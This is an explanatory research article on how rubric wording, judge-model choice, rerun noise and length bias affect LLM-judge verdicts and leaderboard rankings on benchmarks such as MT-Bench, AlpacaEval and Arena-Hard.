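# How Rubric Wording Shapes LLM Judge Rankings, and the Case for Publishing Per-Criterion Scores

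## What an LLM judge is told and what it returns

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares the answers of other language models. Researchers and AI companies use LLM judges to run benchmarks whose prompts have no single right answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts for comparing models. The judge works from a rubric, which is a set of written instructions that define a good answer. Each quality the rubric names, such as accuracy, clarity, brevity or structure, is a criterion. The benchmark combines the judge's decisions over many prompts into one score per model and ranks the models by that score.

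Among the best-known rubrics, one calls for detail and another for concision. Some models habitually write longer answers than others, so readers of the final ranking have reason to care which rubric the judge used.

### Why models grade models

A simple program can mark a multiple-choice question or check a sum, but it can't mark a travel blog post about Hawaii. Writing that post is one of the tasks in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score an answer by its similarity to a reference text, and a good blog post may share hardly a phrase with the reference. People can judge the post, but this takes time and money. Zheng and colleagues therefore proposed using a strong model in place of human raters, because it scales and can explain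 its decisions. They also had reason to expect its judgments to resemble people's, since developers often train chat models on human feedback.

LLM judges are meant to approximate human preference. The same team set up Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Its ranking became the standard against which automatic benchmarks are checked. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, call it a "silver standard" because internet voters have their own biases. Votes take time to gather, so a developer who wants to test a new version the same day needs a faster, cheaper method, such as the automatic benchmark Arena-Hard, which cost about $20 per model to run in 2024.

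### One prompt through a pairwise benchmark

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a pairwise benchmark of 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. The judge sees two answers to the same prompt and decides which is better. One answer always comes from the same baseline model, originally an early GPT-4.

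In an example from the paper's appendix, a user asks for a folk melody in ABC notation, which writes music in plain letters. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each supply one. The judge receives the request, the rubric and both melodies, labeled Assistant A and Assistant B. Following the rubric, it first composes its own melody. It then compares the two submissions, notes that A has the two-part form usual in folk tunes while B is plainer, and sets creativity aside because the task is to imitate a tradition. Its verdict must be one of five labels, which are A significantly better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better and B significantly better. Here it chooses A slightly better. The judge's explanation may run to several paragraphs, but only the label goes into the score.

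Judges can lean towards whichever answer comes first, a fault known as position bias. Arena-Hard therefore runs every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. The two verdicts can differ. For example, the judge might slightly prefer GPT-4's melody in one order and call a tie in the other. There are several defensible ways to handle such a disagreement.

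- Zheng and colleagues award a win only to an answer that the judge prefers in both orders, so this pair is a tie.
- Arena-Hard's own scoring counts a slight preference as one win, a strong preference as three and a tie as half, so GPT-4 collects one and a half wins from the two games.
- Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, codes the five labels from −2 to +2 and averages the two orders. The result here is +0.5, and any positive average counts as a win.

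AlpacaEval, the third benchmark, puts the two answers in random order and uses the probability that the judge assigns to each answer's identifier instead of a label. If the judge assigns 0.55 to one answer and 0.45 to the other, the first answer receives 0.55 of a win. The judge model, rubric, output format, answer order and scoring rule can together be called the judge setup.

The benchmark then averages over prompts. Dubois and colleagues write AlpacaEval's win rate for a model *m* against a baseline *b* as

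$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

where *x* is one of 805 instructions, the two *z* terms are the models' answers to it, and *f* is the judge's probability of preferring the first answer. A model against itself scores 50. Swapping the two models turns a score of 70 into 30. Sorting the models by this number gives the ranking, and the number is an aggregate score: one figure that stands for all of a model's verdicts.

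### Scoring one answer at a time

A judge can also grade a single answer on its own, which removes the need to choose a baseline or swap the order of answers. MT-Bench's published scores use this method. The judge marks each reply from 1 to 10, and the benchmark averages the marks over 160 turns, two for each question.

Zheng and colleagues describe the tradeoff between comparing answers in pairs and marking each one separately. Comparing every pair of models gets expensive because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (20 models make 190 pairs), while the number of single-answer marks grows only in proportion to the number of models. But two answers that both earn an 8 may still differ in a way that a direct comparison would catch, and absolute marks are likely to drift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. Comparing each model with a fixed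 baseline is a compromise that takes one comparison per model on each prompt. For questions with a right answer, such as mathematics, Zheng and colleagues also give the judge a reference solution to check against.

### From wins to a rating

Win rates against one baseline are easy to sort. Chatbot Arena has a harder problem, because its models meet different opponents, and beating a strong model should count for more than beating a weak one. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model *i* a strength β, and assumes that only the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats the other:

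$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

A computer then searches for the set of strengths under which the recorded wins and losses are most likely.

Suppose model A beats the baseline 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and model B beats it 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). Bradley–Terry divides A's odds by B's and predicts that A would beat B at odds of 2 to 1, or about 67% of the time, even though the two were never compared directly.

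Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put the same curve on a different scale. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the site's launch post, ranked its first nine models by Elo from about 4,700 votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the site's current code, which fits a Bradley–Terry model and runs all of LMArena's leaderboards. Arena-Hard also uses Bradley–Terry, with an optional adjustment for length and formatting called style control.

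When models have all faced the same baseline on the same prompts, a plain Bradley–Terry fit ranks them in the same order as their win rates, so it mostly changes the units. It also adds the assumption that each model has a single strength, which rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that if a judge's preferences do form such cycles, the ranking can depend on which model serves as the baseline.

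The Bradley–Terry rating formula also uses only wins, so it treats a win awarded for correct code the same as one awarded for a brisk tone. The rubric affects the ratings only by influencing which label the judge chooses.

### Three judge prompts side by side

The wording below comes from the published prompts. Zheng et al. and Li et al. print theirs in full, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reprints the AlpacaEval prompt for a GPT-4 Turbo judge.

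| Judge prompt | Criterion words | Definitions | Length | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, pairwise | "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" | None | An instruction to ignore it | A short explanation, then A, B or a tie |
| MT-Bench, single answer | The same six | None | No mention | A short explanation, then a mark from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval | "quality and relevance", and the best output "from a human perspective" | None | No mention | One answer's identifier; no tie, no explanation |
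| Arena-Hard | "helpful, relevant, and concise", then "creativity and novelty" and "missing important information" | For the first three only | No instruction to ignore it; excess counts against an answer | Its own answer, an explanation, then one of five labels |

The MT-Bench rubric includes "level of detail" as a criterion, while Arena-Hard's includes "concise". An answer can be both detailed and concise. But when a judge compares a correct two-paragraph answer with a correct two-page one, the two rubrics give it different reasons to favour each.

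Only MT-Bench instructs the judge to disregard length, and it does so in all four pairwise prompts in the paper's appendix but in neither single-answer prompt. This matters because the published MT-Bench score comes from single-answer grading, where the prompt credits detail and doesn't warn about length. Even with the warning, the judge has the awkward task of crediting detail while disregarding the length it adds. AlpacaEval's prompt doesn't mention length. Its maintainers later added length control, a statistical correction applied after judging.

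AlpacaEval's rubric is the least detailed of the three, and the judge in effect has to guess what people would like. Its wording also varies between papers. *UniCBE* (2025) credits AlpacaEval for a differently worded prompt, in which the judge must give "the ranking that the majority of humans would give". Arena-Hard's wording has been more stable. The version that Yorke reprints from the 2.0 release matches the 2024 original, although the maintainers have replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

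### What a rubric can leave open

In education, where the term comes from, a rubric can be much more exacting than any of these. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension, and an atomic rubric is a checklist of yes-or-no items. They class MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as holistic, and treat holistic rubrics as a forerunner of true rubrics. Arena-Hard's prompt has more structure, but its judge still returns a single label. To reach one verdict from several criteria, the judge model has to decide which criteria count, what each one means, how much each one weighs, and what to do when they conflict, wherever the rubric doesn't specify.

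**Which criteria count.** MT-Bench lists its six qualities after "such as", so they are only examples and the judge can add others. Arena-Hard includes creativity only "when needed", and the judge decides when that is. None of the three prompts mentions headings, bullet points or bold type, so they leave open whether formatting should count for an answer, against it, or not at all.

Arena-Hard defines its criteria most fully. It says a helpful answer "correctly responds to the prompt or follows the instructions", and that when a prompt is ambiguous, asking the user for clarification is more helpful than guessing. This makes correctness part of helpfulness, whereas MT-Bench lists "accuracy" separately. Arena-Hard defines concise as "clear and not verbose or excessive", which combines clarity with brevity even though a long answer can be clear. MT-Bench lists both "depth" and "level of detail"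 without explaining how they differ, so a judge that treats them as synonyms may count one quality twice.

None of the three prompts gives explicit weights for its criteria. The Arena-Hard prompt does set the order in which the judge considers them, with errors first, then helpfulness, relevance and concision, then creativity, then omissions. A judge might well mistake this for an order of importance. The judge has to weigh the criteria somehow, because it must still name a winner when one answer is more accurate and the other more creative.

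**What to do when criteria conflict.** This is a separate question from weights, because two rubrics could both call accuracy the most important criterion and still disagree on whether much greater clarity can make up for a small error. Under Arena-Hard's rubric, a longer answer with a useful caveat gains under "missing important information" and may lose under "concise", and the text gives no rule for which should prevail. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure, and suggest separating them in future work.

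Yorke wrote an alternative rubric for the Arena-Hard prompts that makes correctness "primary" and treats helpfulness and safety as constraints. Under its rule for conflicts, an answer that is more helpful but less correct should rate lower. The alternative still assigns no numerical weights, and it no longer lists concision. It also drops the step in which the judge writes its own answer, so the two rubrics differ in procedure as well as criteria.

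Yorke gives both rubrics to the same judge model, GPT-4.1. For example, the judge might compare two answers to a programming question, one with ten lines of correct code and no explanation, the other a well-organised walkthrough with a bug in a rare case. The accuracy-first rubric has a rule for this pair, and the correct code should win. Under Arena-Hard's rubric, the judge should notice the bug, credit the short answer for brevity, mark it down for lacking an explanation, and weigh these points without a rule for doing so. Under either rubric, it returns one of the same five labels, which the benchmark converts to a score from 0 to 100. But the two scores measure different things, so the judge model's name alone does not identify how a ranking was produced.

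## How far a change of wording moves verdicts and rankings

Suppose a benchmark's maintainers revise the rubric, rerun the judge on the same answers, and get a different verdict on a quarter of the prompts. Some of those verdicts would have changed even with the old rubric, because LLM judges don't always give the same verdict on the same input. Others may have changed because the new rubric words the same criterion differently. Only the rest changed because the criteria themselves are different, which is the effect the maintainers wanted.

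Noise in a judge's verdicts averages out over repeated runs. Sensitivity to phrasing is a defect, because two rubrics with the same meaning should produce the same ranking. But a judge is working correctly when it returns new verdicts because the criteria have changed.

### Running the same setup again

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each next word. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most probable word, so the same judge setup should return the same verdict every time, but hosted models don't always do so. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on fixed answers from ten models. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed between runs, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The probable cause is that cloud servers process many requests together, which alters tiny rounding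 errors in the arithmetic, though Ayyagari treats this as a hypothesis.

Yorke found a good deal more noise in Arena-Hard's judge prompt. The experiment holds fixed the benchmark's 500 prompts and the answers of two models, GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) and o3-mini (the baseline). GPT-4.1 judges them under eight setups, which combine three choices:

- the criteria are either Arena-Hard's own or the accuracy-first alternative;
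- the judge either reasons before its verdict or returns the label alone;
- the prompt either has no task description or says that the request comes from a coding-assistance task.

Yorke ran every setup twice and the default setup (Arena-Hard's criteria, with reasoning and no description) a third time. All 17 runs were on one day in October 2026, at temperature zero, on a single dated version of the model. For each prompt, the two answer orders are averaged to give a candidate win, a baseline win or a tie. Test–retest disagreement is the share of prompts whose outcome changes when the same setup runs again.

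The figure for the default setup was 21.2%. The aggregate score still barely changed, at 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 in the three runs. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, but 56 moved towards the candidate and 49 towards the baseline, so most of the movement cancelled out.

The figure is far above Ayyagari's partly because Yorke chose two models whose published comparison is close to 50%, which makes many outcomes close. Each outcome also depends on two judge calls, either of which can change on a rerun. The scoring rule matters less, since counting averages of half a point as ties instead of wins lowers the figure only to 19.3%. Yorke suspects that the output format may matter most, since only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed when the label-only setups were rerun. Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ayyagari's judges also wrote explanations before giving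 a verdict.

Close calls account for most of the instability. A rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes where a separate run of the default setup gave an exact tie, compared with around 5% where that run gave a strong preference.

### Subtracting the noise from a rubric change

With a fifth of outcomes changing on their own, a raw count of changes after a rubric edit means little. Yorke therefore reports the excess over test–retest disagreement. For two setups *A* and *B*,

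$$\text{excess}(A,B) = F_{AB} - \frac{F_{AA} + F_{BB}}{2}$$

where *F* with subscripts *AB* is the share of prompts whose outcome differs between a run of *A* and a run of *B*, averaged over every such pairing. The other two terms are the test–retest disagreement of each setup.

Outcomes under the accuracy-first criteria differed from those under the default setup on 26.9% of prompts. But outcomes also differed between repeat runs of the same setup, on 21.2% of prompts for the default and 19.3% for accuracy-first, an average of 20.25%. Subtracting that average from 26.9% leaves 6.65 percentage points, which Yorke reports as 6.7, so about three quarters of the apparent effect of the new criteria was noise.

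| Change from the default setup | Change in aggregate score | Outcomes that differ | Setup's own test–retest disagreement | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy-first criteria | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy-first criteria and label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

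A little algebra shows what the excess measures. Suppose that, for a given prompt, setup *A* produces outcome *k* with probability *p*, and setup *B* produces it with probability *q*. If runs are independent, the expected excess for that prompt is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

which is zero only when both setups give the prompt the same mixture of outcomes. Squaring makes small shifts look smaller still. If the candidate wins 60% of runs under *A* and 40% under *B*, and the baseline wins the rest, a run of *A* and a run of *B* disagree 52% of the time. Each setup disagrees with itself 48% of the time, so the excess is only 4 points, although the candidate's chance of winning has dropped by 20. With a judge this noisy, a modest excess can conceal a sizeable shift in what the judge tends to prefer.

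The accuracy-first criteria lowered the aggregate score by only 0.49 points, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. Even so, switching from the default setup to these criteria reversed the winner on 5.1% of prompts, compared with 2.0% when the default setup was rerun. The reversals and the moves into and out of ties happened to balance for these two models, but they may not for another pair, especially if one model's habits suit one of the rubrics.

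Asking for the label alone had a much larger effect, mostly by producing ties. The tie rate rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, while only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The candidate's average score fell from 53.45 to 49.36, moving it from slightly ahead of the baseline to slightly behind. The label-only prompt also drops the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes, so the missing explanation may not be the cause.

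The coding description had the weakest effect. It is true of the 253 coding prompts and false of the other 247, which are mathematics problems. Oddly, the excess was larger on the mathematics prompts, at 5.5 points, than on the coding prompts, where it was 2.2 points and too small to distinguish from zero.

These results don't establish which setup is more accurate, because Yorke had no human labels and could check the answers to only four prompts. One was a programming problem with three worked examples. The candidate's code failed all three, and the baseline's passed them. In an earlier run in May 2026, the default setup still gave the candidate a decisive win, while the accuracy-first setup preferred the baseline. The default setup also preferred the baseline when it was rerun in August. A single case can't give an error rate, but here either changing the rubric or repeating the run corrected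 the mistake.

### From unstable verdicts to unstable ranks

Cancellation keeps the aggregate score stable, but a model's rank also depends on how close the other models' scores are. Yorke used Arena-Hard's own method to score GPT-4.1 mini on the three unchanged runs of the default setup, alongside the published judgments of 27 other models. It ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Several models score within about two points of it, so a one-point change is enough to move it four places.

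Ayyagari's larger set of reruns is more reassuring about the top of a ranking. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs, though some middle ranks swapped. With the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs of the same judge. Four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate statistically under the Gemini judge. Most of that uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts, so it would remain even with a perfectly repeatable judge.

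Yorke's experiment doesn't measure how much a rubric change reorders a leaderboard, because it applied the alternative rubrics to the answers of only two models and used the default rubric for the 28-model comparison. It also changed several instructions at once, so no part of the 6.7 points can be attributed to any one word. It covers one benchmark and one main judge, and all the repeats were run on a single day.

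Yorke recommends that evaluators who rely on individual verdicts choose a few plausible alternative setups before seeing results, run them alongside the main one, and name them in the report. For each setup, they should give the change in aggregate score and the share of prompts whose outcome changed, along with the same two figures for an unchanged repeat. Every setup needs its own repeat because test–retest disagreement ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% across the eight setups. This may be more than necessary for a leaderboard that reports only an overall score, but it matters more when developers use verdicts individually, for instance as training labels or to detect that a new model version has got worse.

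### The same request in different words

An experiment that isolates phrasing has to keep the request constant. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) built 880 test items from datasets that people had already labeled, and gave each to 25 judges under two differently worded instructions. For example, a judge answers yes or no to "Is this statement factually correct?" under one wording, and to whether the statement is accurate under another. Each judge also saw the same wording twice, so that its agreement with itself could serve as a ceiling. The published measure is the agreement between wordings minus this self-agreement, in effect Yorke's excess with the sign reversed.

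Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks they tried. The average loss was 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 5.7 for deciding whether a statement is true, 4.5 for picking the response that people preferred, and 3.4 for picking the more relevant passage. They had set 2 points as the smallest loss that mattered. After they accounted for models from the same vendor tending to behave alike, only the coherence and factuality losses clearly exceeded that threshold. The loss on the preference task, which most resembles a pairwise benchmark, narrowly fell short of being clearly above 2 points.

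Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale. It gives a judge more ways to change its rating than a yes-or-no question does, and most of the disagreements were by a single point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the ratings into high and low, the loss shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. This is a concern for 1-to-10 ratings of single answers, such as those in MT-Bench, although the study didn't test a ten-point scale.

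They also noticed that unreliable judges can look robust. A judge that often contradicts itself on identical prompts has little agreement to lose when the prompt is paraphrased, so its measured loss falls towards zero. They therefore decline to interpret any result where self-agreement is below 90%. Yorke's default setup agreed with itself on only 78.8% of prompts, so by that standard its 6.7-point excess is hard to interpret. It could well understate how far the accuracy-first criteria shifted the judge.

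The main weakness of JudgeSense is that no one independent checked whether its paired instructions mean the same thing. The instructions are also only a sentence or two long, far shorter than a benchmark rubric. Its judges include no OpenAI models, so it doesn't cover the GPT-4.1 judge that Yorke used.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, did test OpenAI models, but on a much smaller scale. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of answers to ten questions under two prompts, with 20 trials per question for each judge and prompt. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 pairings of judge and question. This is hard to compare with the apparently smaller effect in JudgeSense, because the answers were deliberately well matched and one prompt added step-by-step instructions, which makes it more than a paraphrase. In Yagubyan's main experiment, which ran every comparison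 50 times, a majority of 20 trials matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time, so noise might also explain one or two of the five changes.

That main experiment ran at the default temperature of 1, and an average of 13.6% of trials went against the majority verdict for their question. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Setting the temperature to zero is clearly worth doing, though some noise remains.

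### Rankings under several judge prompts

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked many models under rubrics for different qualities and reported how well the rankings correlate. Such a study would give the most direct evidence on whether rubric wording decides which model wins.

The nearest substitute is a safety study, Zhang (2026), *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* It uses 12 judge prompts that share one definition of a harmful answer. The prompts ask the judge either to check an answer claim by claim or to make one overall assessment, and they either describe the judge as an expert or don't. Each of the four combinations comes in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 prompts to judge six models' answers to 400 harmful requests.

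The measured rates of harmful answers varied widely. DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording within a single combination could move it by 20 points. Zhang didn't rerun the prompts unchanged, but random changes would largely cancel out over 400 requests, so noise is unlikely to explain swings this large.

The ranking was much steadier. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The average τ across Zhang's prompts was 0.89, so with six models, two prompts disagreed on average about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs.

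Scores can move this far without changing the ranks because a stricter wording raises most models' rates together. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a similar pattern when ten judges marked 600 answers right or wrong. Prompt design rarely affected the judges' accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered their leniency by up to 28.9 percentage points.

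A change of wording can reverse the order of models with similar scores. Under one of Zhang's claim-by-claim prompts, 7.9% of GLM-5's answers were judged harmful, compared with 5.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Under the corresponding overall-assessment prompt, the rates were 15.0% and 16.8%, so GLM-5 ranked as the safer of the two. DeepSeek ranked as the least safe model under every prompt.

The 0.89 shouldn't be assumed to hold for rubrics that define a good answer differently, because Zhang's prompts all use the same definition. Switching from a rubric that rewards detail to one that rewards concision could raise some models' scores and lower others', without the common shift that kept these rankings stable. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) did vary the rubric in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, adding a strict version and one that requires evidence first. They used the resulting changes to identify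 individual verdicts that deserve human review, but didn't compare model rankings.

In the missing experiment, an LLM judge would evaluate fixed answers from a few dozen models under two or more rubrics with different priorities. Each rubric would need at least two runs, because a model can move from 11th to 7th even when nothing changes.

### Replacing the judge model

Changing the judge model while keeping the rubric also changes verdicts. Yorke tested this in May 2026 with Arena-Hard's default instructions. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the aggregate score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes, 19.0 percentage points more than repeating the GPT-4.1 setup did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% of outcomes and lowered the score by 3.97 points. These swaps also changed some generation settings, and Yorke ran each new judge only once. Still, both swaps seem to have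 changed more individual outcomes than the accuracy-first rubric did.

The effect on rankings varies a great deal between benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, Ayyagari found τ values between 0.42 and 0.87 for pairs of judges. The lowest values, 0.42 to 0.64, were between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges, which ordered 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite ways. On AlpacaEval the same four judges agreed much more closely, with τ values of 0.87 to 0.96. Ayyagari warns that the low Arena-Hard values are sensitive to a length limit that cut off some of the longer answers.

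*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks with detailed rubrics, is at the other extreme. Three replacement judges ranked its 18 models almost exactly as the original judge had (τ between 0.974 and 0.987), each putting one or two of the 153 model pairs in a different order. The original judge's agreement with legal experts was lower, at 0.80 on a subset of six models, so judges can agree closely with one another and still differ from human opinion in the same way.

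*Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests how well models personalize their answers, compared two judges using the same prompt. Their rankings of 11 models had a Spearman correlation (where 1 means identical order) of 0.91 on one metric and 0.66 on another. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, reports that changing the judge often reorders the models.

The choice of judge model plausibly matters less when the rubric specifies what to look for and the models being ranked differ widely, and more when the verdict is a matter of taste. Nobody has tested this by varying one factor at a time, and *LexRubric* differs from the other benchmarks in too many respects to settle it.

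### When the criterion reverses and the verdict doesn't

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that verdicts can also stay the same when they should change. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote specific criteria, and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, decide whether an answer met a criterion. They then reversed the criterion's meaning and asked again about the same answer. For example, an answer that passes because it recommends a treatment should fail once the criterion requires the opposite.

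When a criterion was reversed, the judge's verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. In nearly all the remaining cases (82.4% for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama), the judge declared both the original criterion and its reversal violated.

Some of those double failures may be legitimate. An answer that never mentions a treatment fails both a criterion requiring it to recommend the treatment and one requiring it to advise against the treatment. A good judge could fail an answer on both criteria unless the reversed one is a strict negation of the original. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but another model had written them. The true error rate is probably somewhat lower than the headline figures.

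A companion experiment kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge two answers, one written to satisfy the criterion and one written to violate it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It reversed the verdicts in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest.

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone, without seeing the answer. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, it scored between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. They take this as a sign that the rubric's wording carries its own signal about the verdict, but acknowledge that some criteria may just be harder to meet. For example, most answers will fail a criterion that requires an exact drug dose, under any competent judge. The reversal experiments are better evidence of a fault because they compare each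 case with itself.

Older work suggests that even a capable judge may benefit little from a rubric's details. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts that only named a criterion with prompts that defined it and described every score level. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.468 with the first kind of prompt and 0.469 with the second. The model evidently applied its own meanings of "coherence" and "fluency" with or without the definitions. This is harmless as long as those meanings match the rubric's, but they don't match when a criterion is reversed.

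A synonym can change a verdict when a reversal can't, and one explanation may cover both findings. Suppose a judge's training gives it a general standard for good answers, so that it favours one verdict before the rubric has any influence. If that preference is weak, even an irrelevant choice of words can change the verdict, but if it is strong, a contrary instruction may not. Yorke's results fit the first case, since rubric changes mostly affected prompts on which the default setup had shown little preference. The second case would explain why Qwen tends to declare everything violated. This explanation is only a sketch, and none of these experiments examined a judge's internal workings to confirm it.

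A paraphrase test alone can't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that always answers "violated" is perfectly consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues state that their measure gives a perfect score to a judge that is wrong in the same way under both wordings. A fair examination would pair the paraphrase test with a reversal test, in which the verdict should change.

### Whether stronger judges do better

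Larger models don't reliably handle rewording better. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points from rewording on the factuality task. On the relevance task, the middle model did best and the largest did worst. Newer models didn't consistently do better either. On coherence, a recent Gemini Flash model lost 6.2 points and an older one lost 29.8, but Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, lost 33.0.

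A judge that gives consistent verdicts on reruns can still change them when the wording changes. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Ayyagari's Claude judges, was by far the steadiest on reruns, changing only 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts, while the larger Sonnet 4.5 changed about 5%. In JudgeSense, the same Haiku model agreed with itself on 99.8% of the coherence ratings, but its agreement fell by 20.6 points when the wording of the instruction changed.

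The evidence on changes in meaning is too thin to support a conclusion. Bagaria and colleagues write that their findings don't reflect a limit on model capacity, but they tested only one judge, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024. It would be surprising if the best current models failed a reversed criterion two times in three. The same reversal test would be cheap to run on a frontier judge, but until someone publishes the results, benchmark designers can't assume that their judge will follow a rubric that conflicts with its own preferences.

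## Which models gain when brevity or detail is rewarded

A judge has a length bias if it tends to prefer the longer, or the shorter, of two equally good answers. A rubric can create a similar preference on purpose, as the MT-Bench rubric does by crediting "level of detail" and the Arena-Hard rubric does by rewarding "concise" answers. Either way, the preference changes a ranking only if some models write more than others.

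*AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge spoken answers, found that its judges tended to prefer the longer of two answers that people had rated as equal. The rank correlation still stayed above 0.9, because these ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the preference didn't favour any particular model.

### From a preference about length to a change in rank

A short formula combines the two conditions:

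$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + \beta\,\ell)$$

- *P*(win) is the probability that the judge prefers a model's answer to the baseline's.
- *q* is the quality gap, meaning how much better the model's answer is when length is left aside. It is negative if the baseline's answer is better.
- *ℓ* is the length gap, measured in units of a typical length difference on the benchmark. It is +1 if the model's answer is longer by one unit and −1 if it is shorter by one.
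- *β* is the judge's response to length. It is positive for a judge that prefers longer answers, negative for one that prefers shorter answers, and zero for one that ignores length.
- *σ* is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. It is the same curve that Bradley–Terry ratings use.

Suppose a model's answers are slightly worse than the baseline's (*q* = −0.2) and one unit longer (*ℓ* = +1). A judge that ignores length prefers them σ(−0.2) = 45% of the time. For the same answers, the figure rises to σ(0.4) = 60% if the rubric rewards detail and moves *β* to +0.6, and falls to σ(−0.6) = 35% if it penalises padding and moves *β* to −0.4.

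Adding a terse model, whose answers are slightly better than the baseline's and one unit shorter, turns this into a leaderboard.

| Model | Length ignored (β = 0) | Detail rewarded (β = +0.6) | Padding penalised (β = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse (q = +0.1, ℓ = −1) | 52% | 38% | 62% |
| Baseline | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Wordy (q = −0.2, ℓ = +1) | 45% | 60% | 35% |

Rewarding detail reverses the order. Penalising padding keeps the order but stretches the gap between first and last from 7 points to 27.

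The same preference matters less when the quality gap is large. A wordy model with *q* = +2 already wins 88% of the time, and a *β* of +0.6 raises that to only 93%. Length bias therefore mostly reorders models of similar quality, which noise and rewording can also reorder.

### How AlpacaEval took length out of its scores

AlpacaEval's maintainers didn't adjust for length at first, because people in their early data also tended to prefer longer answers. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for length much further than a person's. To measure how far, Dubois and colleagues told six models to "Answer with as much detail as possible", and then to be as concise as possible without omitting anything necessary. The baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, won 64.3% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be detailed, and 22.9%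 when told to be concise.

Their remedy, published in 2024, was a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The *θ* terms are the general strengths of the model *m* and the baseline *b*. In the last term, *γ* is the difficulty of instruction *x*, and the *ψ* terms measure how much each model's results depend on that difficulty. Together, these terms serve the same purpose as *q* in the simpler formula.

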